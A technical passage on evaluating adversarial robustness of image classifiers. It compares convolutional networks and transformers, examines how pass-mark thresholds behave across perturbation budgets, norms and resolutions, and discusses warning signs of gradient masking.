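All four networks fail a 40% threshold in the top row and pass it in the bottom row. Among the networks with a stem, the convolutional one leads by 3.2 points at first, trails by 2.1 after the second step and leads by 1.4 at the end. The test used 5,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

The final gap between the two families is 4.6 points without the stem, so the stem removes about two thirds of it. Larger networks are similarly close. With a stem and equally long training, a ConvNeXt-B reached 56.14% and a ViT-B reached 54.66%. A Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, scored 56.16% in another group's work. The best older residual network in the same comparison, a ResNet-101, scored 41.02%. The transformers' lead on ImageNet is therefore probably due in part to the age of many of the listed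 convolutional networks.

Singh and colleagues' results may also explain why three XCiT transformers on the CIFAR leaderboards did much better on CIFAR-100 than their CIFAR-10 scores would suggest. The three are 2.0 to 3.8 points above the straight line fitted to the 25 recipes. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained them on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR. Singh and colleagues did the same with two ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks. The ConvNeXts scored 55.97% and 58.17% on CIFAR-10 and 32.30% and 34.24% on CIFAR-100, which puts them 2.3 and 2.5 points above the line. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, a transformer trained on CIFAR and generated pictures, is only 1.0 point above it. This comparison covers only six networks, but it suggests that the extra CIFAR-100 accuracy comes from the ImageNet training and not from attention.

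### Test resolution and larger budgets

ImageNet software resizes every picture before the network sees it, so a tester has to choose a resolution. Increasing it from 224 to 256 pixels per side gives an attacker 31% more values to change at the same ℓ∞ budget, which ought to make the attack stronger. Singh and colleagues tested this on a ConvNeXt-B with a stem, trained only at 224 pixels and 4/255:

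| Budget | 192 pixels | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, robust accuracy rises with resolution at first, because the network also recognises larger pictures better. At 8/255, the attacker's advantage grows faster, and the 320-pixel score is 2.5 points below the score at the training size. The choice of resolution alone would decide whether the network reaches a 55% threshold at 4/255. Testers normally use CIFAR-10 pictures at their original 32 pixels, so they don't face this choice.

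The same ConvNeXt-B passes a 40% mark at 6/255, which is beyond its training budget, but fails at 8/255, where it scores 30.4%. Another 25 epochs of adversarial training at 8/255 raised that score to 33.2%, the best result at that budget in Singh and colleagues' comparison. An XCiT-L scored 28.7% and a ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Every ImageNet network in the comparison, whether convolutional or transformer, would therefore fail a 40% mark at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

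### Are transformers more robust?

Early comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks reached conflicting conclusions. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes one group of papers that found transformers more robust and another that found them about as vulnerable as convolutional networks. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the networks were trained and how strong the attacks were.

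Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their plain transformers had first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, while the convolutional networks had trained only on the standard set of about 1.3 million. This difference can't fully explain the result, because hybrids of the two designs, which the paper lists as trained only on the standard set, were also more robust. None of the networks was adversarially trained. Aldahdooh and colleagues considered doing this but decided they couldn't make the comparison fair.

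Shao, Shi and colleagues also found transformers more robust in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021). They linked this to transformers relying less on high-frequency patterns, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. They used public models that different developers had tuned separately, arguing that a single shared recipe could favour one family of models.

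In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021), the supposed advantage disappears. The comparison included convolutional networks with large-scale pre-training similar to the transformers', as well as ordinary residual networks. These are three of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031, measured on pictures that the networks had classified correctly:

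| Network | Single-step attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained convolutional (BiT-M-R101x3) | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Pre-trained transformer (ViT-L-16) | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary convolutional (ResNet-56) | 23.0% | 0.0% |

APGD, the gradient-based search in AutoAttack, reduced the accuracy of every network in the study to zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under the single-step attack, two of these three networks would pass a 40% accuracy threshold.

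Mahmood and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between model families. On CIFAR-10, examples made for a pre-trained convolutional network fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time. A transformer that resists such examples may therefore still have no robustness to attacks designed for it.

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used largely aligned training settings, though it is sometimes grouped with the mismatched comparisons. All 49 architectures trained for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation, and only the optimiser differed between families. Transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks, although most of these networks had no adversarial training either. The ranking also depended on the test. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at a perturbation size of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

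Aligning the training settings also has a drawback. With these settings, a ViT-B/16 reached only 66.6% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a ResNet-50, which gives some support to Shao and colleagues' objection. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points for the ResNet-50 and 6.5 points for the transformer, leaving the transformer with slightly higher clean accuracy.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) makes the comparison most directly relevant to pass marks. It tests a ResNet-50 against a transformer, DeiT-S, of similar size and clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the transformer classified 22.1% of attacked images correctly and the ResNet-50 17.8% at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness unit on the 0–255 scale. At the standard budget of 4/255, both scored zero, so the transformer's lead at the smaller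 budget has no bearing on a pass mark at 4/255.

Bai and colleagues then gave both networks adversarial training at 4/255:

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

An activation function is a rule that a network applies to its internal numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a sharp corner in the function. GELU, the default in transformers, is a smooth version of ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the convolutional network closed the nine-point gap.

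Even this comparison is not fully matched, because Bai and colleagues trained each network with a recipe that worked for it. The transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's training collapse, and the convolutional recipe cut the transformer's robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%. Such a result can change when somebody finds a better recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised DeiT-S's robust accuracy to 37.90%. Singh and colleagues list four plain ViT-S networks of identical size, from four research groups, with robust accuracies of 36.56%, 37.88%, 39.24% and 44.04%, so only one passes a 40% threshold.

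After adversarial training at the standard perturbation budgets, well-tuned transformers and convolutional networks of similar size are usually within about two points of each other in robust accuracy. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that either family is more robust.

### Does more ordinary data help?

Many current vision models are trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet, often made up of images paired with captions. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text.

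The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the model gets wrong after the attack. On average, it fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. By this estimate, increasing the training data about 18,000-fold, from the smallest collection to the largest, lowers the rate by 13.5 points, about as much as making the model ten times larger. The two effects are hard to separate because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Most of the CLIP models did worse than expected for their amount of training data, possibly because captioned pictures from the web are of lower quality.

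These figures can't be converted into robust accuracy, because the attacks didn't limit the size of the change to each image or search for the worst case. They overlaid geometric masks on images, changed their style, or added noise and blur. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, which isn't evidence that it would pass a 40% robust accuracy threshold at 4/255.

Ordinary data would probably not be enough. Mahmood and colleagues' pre-trained networks all scored zero under APGD, and Shao and colleagues found that pre-training on larger sets of unaltered pictures did not significantly improve adversarial robustness. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and gained nothing over starting from one trained on the standard set. Wu and colleagues' 50 million pictures helped so much because the network trained on attacked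 versions of them.

### One pass mark for every family?

Robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget measures the same thing for a transformer as for a convolutional network if the attack works equally well on both. Debenedetti and colleagues checked the attack on XCiT-S12. The model still classified 2,345 test images correctly after AutoAttack's two gradient-based searches. FAB then made it misclassify one of them and Square Attack none, so there was no obvious sign of masked gradients.

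If the pass mark is an absolute requirement, it should therefore be the same for every family. But a mark that is supposed to show competent training has to rise as the best available recipe improves. On ImageNet, a mark of 40% would have been above the best result for a plain ViT-S until Singh and colleagues reached 44.04%, and it is now well below what small networks of either family can achieve. Separate marks for the two families wouldn't solve this, because they would mostly reflect how much effort people had put into tuning each family.

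Architecture does matter when a tester uses an ℓ∞ score to judge robustness in general. The plain ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-S with a stem have nearly equal ℓ∞ scores, 48.60% and 48.08%, so almost any ℓ∞ threshold would pass both or fail both. But the ConvNeXt-T scores 38.02% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 14.88% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, while the ViT-S scores 50.40% and 26.68%. Adding a stem to the ConvNeXt-T raises its ℓ2 score to 48.42% and its ℓ1 score to 24.52%, but raises its ℓ∞ score by less than a point. Most of the difference between the two networks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks therefore comes from their first few layers, and setting a separate threshold for each family would not account for it.

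## Does it hold at other perturbation sizes and in other norms?

A larger perturbation budget (ε) can only lower a model's robust accuracy, so a 40% pass mark gets harder to reach as ε grows. The ConvNeXt-B in the resolution test, for example, passes at 6/255 and fails at 8/255. Models lose accuracy at different rates, and some overtake others as ε grows, so different models may pass even if a tester lowers the mark to match the larger budget.

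### Robustness curves

For each test picture, let $r$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong, with $r = 0$ if the answer is wrong already. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures for which $r$ is larger than ε:

$$A(\varepsilon) = P(r > \varepsilon).$$

Suppose five pictures have $r$ equal to 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is then 80% without an attack, 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. The robustness curve plots accuracy against every possible budget. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. Attacks often find a change somewhat larger than $r$, so measured curves tend to lie above the true ones.

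Here are points on the curves of two invented models:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 78% | 61% | 43% | 26% | 6% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 59% | 50% | 41% | 24% |

A scores higher than B at perturbation sizes up to 4/255, and B scores higher from 6/255. A passes a 60% threshold at 4/255 and B fails it, but the results are reversed for a 40% threshold at 8/255. No threshold at 8/255 would let A pass and B fail, because B scores higher there.

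Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that which of two classifiers is more robust can switch any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, such as 2 and 6 in one and 4 and 8 in the other, they construct a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one list and the second at every budget in the other.

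Real curves are unlikely to cross back and forth like that. Even if they do, robust accuracy never rises as the perturbation budget grows, so a model that reaches 40% at 8/255 also reaches at least 40% at every smaller budget in the same norm. A model that falls short of 40% at 8/255 may or may not reach it at 4/255.

### How often do real models change places?

Risse and colleagues tested five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different training methods. These are their results, converted from error to robust accuracy:

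| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training (MMR+AT) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss with provable guarantees (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins in several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Kendall's τ between the rankings is 0.8 for 4/255 and 8/255, 0.4 for 1/255 and 4/255, and 0.2 for 1/255 and 8/255. A couple of the rank changes involve gaps of a single point, but the fall of adversarial training from first to nearly last among the robust methods is far too large to be noise. All five networks pass a 40% threshold at 1/255 (one only just), one passes at 4/255 and none pass at 8/255.

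These networks have only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the best of them scores 27% at 8/255, while the weakest of the 25 recipes compared earlier scores 50.72%. So the table shows that reordering happens at ordinary budgets, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens among strong models. Many papers don't test for this. Of 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

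Dong, Fu and colleagues measured eight larger CIFAR-10 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. In the table below, the single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the iterative attack is BIM, which works like PGD without the random start. The last column gives the median size of the smallest successful change, which is also the budget at which accuracy under the iterative attack drops to 50%. For comparison, 8/255 is about 0.031.

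| Model | Clean accuracy | Single-step, 8/255 | Iterative, 8/255 | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial training with a modified loss) | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 0.037 |
| PGD-AT (standard adversarial training) | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 0.030 |
| Convex (provable training) | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 0.016 |
| RSE (random noise, averaged answers) | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 0.018 |
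| ADP (several diverse networks) | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 0.008 |
| JPEG (compresses the input) | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 0.008 |
| Res-56 (ordinary training) | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| DeepDefense (regularized training) | 79.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.001 |

The ranking of RSE and Convex reverses as the budget grows. At 0.017, a little over 4/255, RSE is above 50% and Convex is below. At 8/255, Convex leads by almost 11 points. RobustBench would exclude RSE for its use of randomness, so this reversal couldn't appear on that leaderboard.

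The ranking of the two adversarially trained models changes at least twice as the perturbation grows. PGD-AT is 2.4 points ahead on unmodified pictures, and TRADES is 8.5 points ahead at 8/255. Dong and colleagues report that TRADES still leads at 0.05 but that PGD-AT is ahead again at 0.15. They cite this second change as a reason to distrust comparisons at a single budget. It shouldn't worry anyone who tests at 8/255, though, because 0.15 is nearly five times that budget and exceeds 27/255, the largest budget at which the CIFAR-10 training pictures are certain to stay separable.

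The order of the models is fairly stable. Of the 28 pairs of models, 25 have the same order by median smallest change as by accuracy at 8/255, two are tied on one measure, and only RSE and Convex are reversed. But the eight models range from not robust at all to fairly robust, which makes it easy for the two measures to agree.

Some of the numbers are probably also too high. Croce and colleagues noted that the benchmark left out several strong attacks and in a few cases found more robustness than the original papers had reported. PGD-AT appears to be one of these cases, since Dong and colleagues report 48.3% for it, while Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% with twenty-step PGD on a network with the same clean accuracy.

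### Budgets at which every model scores zero, or none is tested

At 8/255, the iterative attack reduces both Res-56 and DeepDefense to 0.0%, so both fail any pass mark above zero and the scores no longer rank them. This floor effect hides the fact that DeepDefense, the supposed defence, is easier to fool than the ordinary Res-56, as the last column shows. The same effect appears in Bai and colleagues' comparison, where a transformer's lead of about four points at a tiny budget became a tie at zero at 4/255.

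As the perturbation budget shrinks towards zero, robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy, so models end up ranked by clean accuracy. For Dong and colleagues' eight models, that ranking is almost unrelated to the ranking at 8/255. Of the 28 pairs of models, 13 are in the same order in both rankings, 14 are in the opposite order, and one is tied.

A weaker attack can keep ordinary models' accuracy above zero, and people who compare large numbers of these models tend to use one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 public ImageNet models, with and without adversarial training. The score is the geometric mean of accuracy under the single-step attack and under PGD, relative to clean accuracy. The paper reports that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions, which supports using the weaker attacks to compare groups of models, such as those with and without adversarial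 training. The difference between those two groups is large enough to show up under almost any attack. The result doesn't establish that a threshold set with the weaker attacks has an equivalent under AutoAttack, or that AutoAttack can separate two ordinary models when it reduces the accuracy of both to zero.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes when one accuracy is near zero. If Res-56 has 21.6% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0.0% under the stronger one, the mean is zero. If it classifies ten of 10,000 images correctly under the stronger attack, the mean rises to about 1.5%.

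A weaker attack can also hide differences in robustness. ADP and PGD-AT both score 56.0% under the single-step attack, so a pass mark on that score would not distinguish them, but they score 12.2% and 48.3% under the iterative attack. It's better to keep the strong attack and reduce the perturbation budget, which separates weak models without overstating their robustness.

### Budgets at which the picture itself changes

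An adversarial example is defined as an altered input whose correct label stays the same. At large perturbation budgets the correct label may change, and a model is then marked wrong for an answer that a person would also give.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the 94-layer network that leads the CIFAR-10 list with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions.

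Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In about 39% of the invalid ones, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

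On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. If they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%. Removing the invalid pictures raises their accuracy to 96.46% and the network's from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The same paper reaches a similar figure by a quite different route. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated data of perfect quality, it is

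$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ is left. Converted to accuracy, that remainder corresponds to a plateau near 90%. By their estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

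The 90% figure is uncertain. There were only three raters, all on the research team. The scaling estimate extrapolates a long way, since no network in the study got past 74%, and it assumes that the kind of network and training stay the same. The agreement between the two figures could be partly luck. Still, the 727 invalid pictures are direct evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show.

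This is compatible with the earlier result that a perfect classifier exists at 8/255. That result follows from the distance between different classes in the training set, which is at least 0.212. An altered horse that looks like a dog is still within 8/255 of the original horse and further than that from every dog in the training set. A classifier that had the original pictures to compare with could label it "horse", even though a person, or a network that judges pictures as people do, would say "dog".

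So the highest sensible score at 8/255 is probably about 90 to 93%. A model that got all 727 invalid pictures wrong and every other picture right would score about 93%. The range isn't fixed, because the invalid pictures came from an attack on one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so attacking a better model might produce more invalid pictures.

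Excluding the invalid images changes a 40% threshold only slightly. A model that scores 40% on the full set and fails on all 727 invalid images scores 43% on the valid ones. A 95% threshold would be a mistake, because a model could reach it only by disagreeing with people on some of the invalid images. At 16/255, the share of invalid images is presumably larger and the highest sensible threshold lower.

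This problem arises at different budgets on other datasets. Risse and colleagues examined 10,000 German traffic sign photographs and found that, once duplicates and corrupted pictures were removed, the closest two from different classes were 0.07 apart in ℓ∞. Half of that distance is about 9/255, so perfect robustness on those pictures is still just possible at a budget of 8/255 but impossible at 16/255.

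### Changing the norm

Robustness in one norm guarantees only limited robustness in another. A change with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.031 can't move any pixel value by more than 0.031, so robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 (about 0.031) guarantees robustness at ℓ2 0.031. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which is sixteen times larger. In the other direction, robustness at ℓ2 1.74 would guarantee robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but 1.74 is about three and a half times the standard ℓ2 budget.

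Linear classifiers show why no general conversion exists. Suppose an image has two values, and classifier A uses only the first while classifier B uses their sum. An attacker has to change the first value by 0.10 to flip A's output and the sum by 0.16 to flip B's.

| Smallest change that flips the answer | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Classifier B | 0.08 | 0.113 |

A is more robust in ℓ∞ and B is more robust in ℓ2. Risse and colleagues prove that for any single linear classifier, the ℓ2 curve is the ℓ∞ curve stretched by a constant factor. That factor is 1 for A and √2 for B. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the factor can be anywhere from 1 to about 55, depending on how many of those values the classifier relies on. For neural networks, the factor can differ from one image to the next.

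The reversal also occurs in trained networks. Risse and colleagues compared MMR-UNIV with a version of MMR+AT trained for ℓ2 attacks. MMR+AT was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but MMR-UNIV was more robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are common in the literature.

Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carries over to ℓ2 attacks to some extent. Dong and colleagues found that models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also more robust than the other defences under ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ score is therefore useful for telling adversarially trained models from the rest, but much less useful for separating two adversarially trained models. The plain ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-S with a stem, discussed in the previous section, had equal ℓ∞ scores but differed by 12 points in ℓ2.

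### Changes that no norm describes well

An attacker can also bend a picture slightly, moving a swan's neck by a pixel or two. The picture looks almost the same, but many pixel values change a lot, so the ℓ∞ distance can be large. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested these elastic attacks along with ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and JPEG attacks, which alter the picture in its JPEG-encoded form. They used six or seven sizes of each type, for a total of 32 attacks. Each network was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against one type of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

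Training against large elastic changes generally raised accuracy under large elastic attacks and lowered it under the other four types of attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks was a better compromise than training against ℓ∞ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and somewhat higher accuracy under all the others, at every size at which ℓ∞ training was useful.

Comparisons between attack types depend on the range of perturbation sizes, so Kang and colleagues chose the ranges carefully. The smallest size of each type was meant to barely reduce the accuracy of a model trained against it, and the largest was meant to reduce accuracy severely or confuse people. To show why the ranges matter, they deliberately cut them unevenly, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results. All the attacks were targeted, meaning each had to produce one particular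 wrong answer, picked at random from 99. This is harder than producing any wrong answer, so the accuracies can't be compared with a leaderboard's.

### The worst of 180 attacks

If a model faces several kinds of attack, its worst result may matter more than its average. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small reference network trained against exactly that attack. A model that scores 12% where the reference scores 40% gets a ratio of 30 out of 100.

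The best average ratio was 67.76. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, so every model's accuracy was 3.3% or lower under at least one attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Dai and colleagues conclude that all existing defences do worse than random guessing in the worst case.

That sounds devastating, but the budgets go well beyond what the models trained for:

| Norm | Training budget | Largest test budget | Test budgets above the training budget |
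|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.1 | 14 of 20 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 of 20 |
| ℓ1 | 7.8 | 30 | 15 of 20 |

(Most of the models trained in only one norm, so for them even more of the tests were unfamiliar.)

The worst case is the minimum over all 180 attacks, so adding a stronger attack can lower it but not raise it. Dividing by the reference network's accuracy partly adjusts for large budgets, since the reference also does badly there. But if a model's accuracy is zero, the ratio is zero regardless of the reference's accuracy.

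The worst case over norms is very different at moderate budgets. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against three norms at once. It classified 47.0% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose the most effective of ℓ∞ 0.03, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12, enough to pass a 40% mark. Dai and colleagues' 16 networks include one trained with the same method at slightly different budgets, and its worst-case ratio there is at most 2.47.

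The two studies also differ in the types of attack they tested. Maini and colleagues didn't test elastic attacks, which bend the picture and were the hardest on average for Dai and colleagues' models. The best model reached an average ratio of only 38.48 on them, and they dominated the worst-case result in a separate experiment with extra training data. The near-zero result therefore probably reflects both the large budgets and the unfamiliar types of attack, but a single minimum doesn't show how much each contributed. The same uncertainty applies to Talluri's 23.5-point drop from ℓ∞ to worst-case accuracy.

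"Worse than random guessing" is also an odd standard. Dai and colleagues saw the worst-case ratio of an ℓ∞-trained network fall quickly during the first 50 rounds of training. They explain that an untrained network guesses, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. A useful network has to respond to the picture, so a strong enough attack can push it below the guessing rate. A worst-case threshold therefore needs to specify the attacks and the maximum size of each, or every useful model will fail it.

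The best-performing model can change too. Among networks that Dai and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the largest had much higher clean accuracy, but the smaller ones did better across the full set of attacks.

### When does one score predict another?

Whether models keep their order at other perturbation sizes depends most on their training budgets. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness against perturbation size for models trained at ℓ∞ 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves change slope at about 0.1. They suspect that the models overfit to that budget, because training moved the decision boundaries just far enough to withstand perturbations of that size. If so, scores at smaller perturbations would be a poor guide to scores at larger ones. Two models trained at 8/255 are therefore more likely to keep their order at 6/255 or 10/255 than a pair trained at 2/255 and 8/255.

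The norm should stay the same, or at least be one that both models trained against. Both scores should be well above the floor, and the smaller budget should be large enough that the ranking doesn't just reflect clean accuracy. These conditions make a stable ranking likely but don't guarantee it, since curves that lie close together can cross at any perturbation size.

The score itself can be predicted only for nearby perturbation sizes. The ConvNeXt-B, tested at its training resolution, scores 56.1% at 4/255 and 43.8% at 6/255. A straight line through those two points predicts 31.5% at 8/255, close to the measured 30.4%. The same line gives a negative accuracy at 14/255.

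## Do the tests for falsely high robustness work elsewhere?

Every score in these comparisons depends on the attack used to measure it. Testers use warning limits to catch gradient masking, but most of these limits come from CIFAR-10 models at a single perturbation budget. Like pass marks, they may not hold for other datasets, architectures or perturbation sizes.

### What the warning signs measure

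The oldest sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, although it has less information to work with.

Another sign is an attack that stops before it has converged, which FOSC in its original sense measures. A large value can mean that the loss surface is too rough to climb or that the tester allowed too few steps. Running the attack for longer can check for the second cause.

Gradients that change direction from one step to the next are a sign of the same roughness. A tester can compute the cosine of the angle between two successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine stays close to 1 on a smooth loss surface and falls below 0 on a very rough one, where each step partly undoes the last.

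A limit on this cosine depends on the step size, though not on the units of the loss. Suppose a network's gradient turns by 20 degrees for every 1/255 that the attack moves. The cosine is then 0.94 with steps of 1/255 and 0.77 with steps of 2/255. A limit of 0.8 would flag only the second test, although the network is the same. Testers who double the budget and keep the number of steps usually double the step size as well.

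### Masking that depends on the random seed

Li and colleagues studied a case in which the same training method sometimes masks gradients and sometimes doesn't. The method is TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, it minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output probabilities from those for the unaltered picture, and β sets the weight of this term.

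Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as their default dataset. In their main comparison of training settings, they trained each setting with ten random seeds. They then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD (PGD-10) and with Square Attack, and called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher. These are two of their models:

| Model | PGD-10 | Square Attack | Gap |
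|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 28.7% | 12.2% | 16.5 points |
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 0.1 points |

Under PGD-10, the unstable model scores 4.3 points higher than the regular one. But its true robust accuracy is at most 12.2%, about half the regular model's accuracy under Square Attack. With a pass mark of 25% under PGD-10, the unstable model would pass and the regular one would fail. A developer who trains ten seeds and keeps the one with the best PGD-10 score will also tend to pick an unstable run if there is one.

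Smaller batches (fewer pictures per training update), lower values of β, higher learning rates and more classes (CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10) all made unstable runs more likely. These directions are probably right, but ten seeds give only a rough estimate of how often runs are unstable. If one setting produced two unstable runs out of ten and another produced six, an exact test would give p = 0.17.

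There is even less evidence across datasets. One comparison has six runs on CIFAR-10, ten on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Even if none of six runs is unstable, the exact 95% interval for the true rate of instability extends to 46%.

If the rate of masking differs between datasets, so does the chance that a warning is correct. Suppose a limit catches 90% of masked models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones on every dataset. About half the warnings are correct on a dataset where 5% of models mask their gradients, compared with 92% where 40% do. So a limit with the same error rates on every dataset can still produce a much larger share of false alarms on CIFAR-10 if masking is rarer there.

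Some unstable runs recovered later in training, which gave Li and colleagues the idea for a remedy. They monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the images whenever it exceeds a threshold. They describe the threshold only as "predefined", and the text gives neither its value nor a way to set it.

That is a gap for anyone who wants to use the remedy on other data. FOSC grows with the budget, and it also grows with the number of mistakes a network makes, because the loss has a larger gradient on pictures the network gets wrong. With the two-class factors from earlier (0.119 when the network is right by 2 and 0.881 when it is wrong by 2), a network that is right on half of the attacked pictures has an average factor of 0.50, and one that is right on a quarter of them has 0.69. The second network could be sound and still have a FOSC about 38% higher, just because its dataset is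 harder.

### Fixed gaps between attacks

Li and colleagues use the eight-point rule to define instability, so it identifies every unstable run in their study by definition and has no measured error rate. A model with 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 17% under Square Attack would count as regular, although nearly a third of its apparent robustness is false.

Auto-ART's limit of 15 points would catch the unstable model in the table by 1.5 points, but it would miss at least one of the other unstable runs. Across the unstable runs, accuracy was on average 14.7 points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, so at least one run had a gap below 15 points. The gap to Square Attack alone can't be larger on the same images, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

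A fixed gap gets harder to reach as robust accuracy falls. This table shows how far the black-box attack must lower accuracy to trigger each rule. The percentages in brackets are the share of the white-box score that must be false.

| Accuracy under the white-box attack | Eight-point rule fires at | 15-point rule fires at |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% (13%) | 45% (25%) |
| 40% | 32% (20%) | 25% (38%) |
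| 20% | 12% (40%) | 5% (75%) |
| 12% | 4% (67%) | never |

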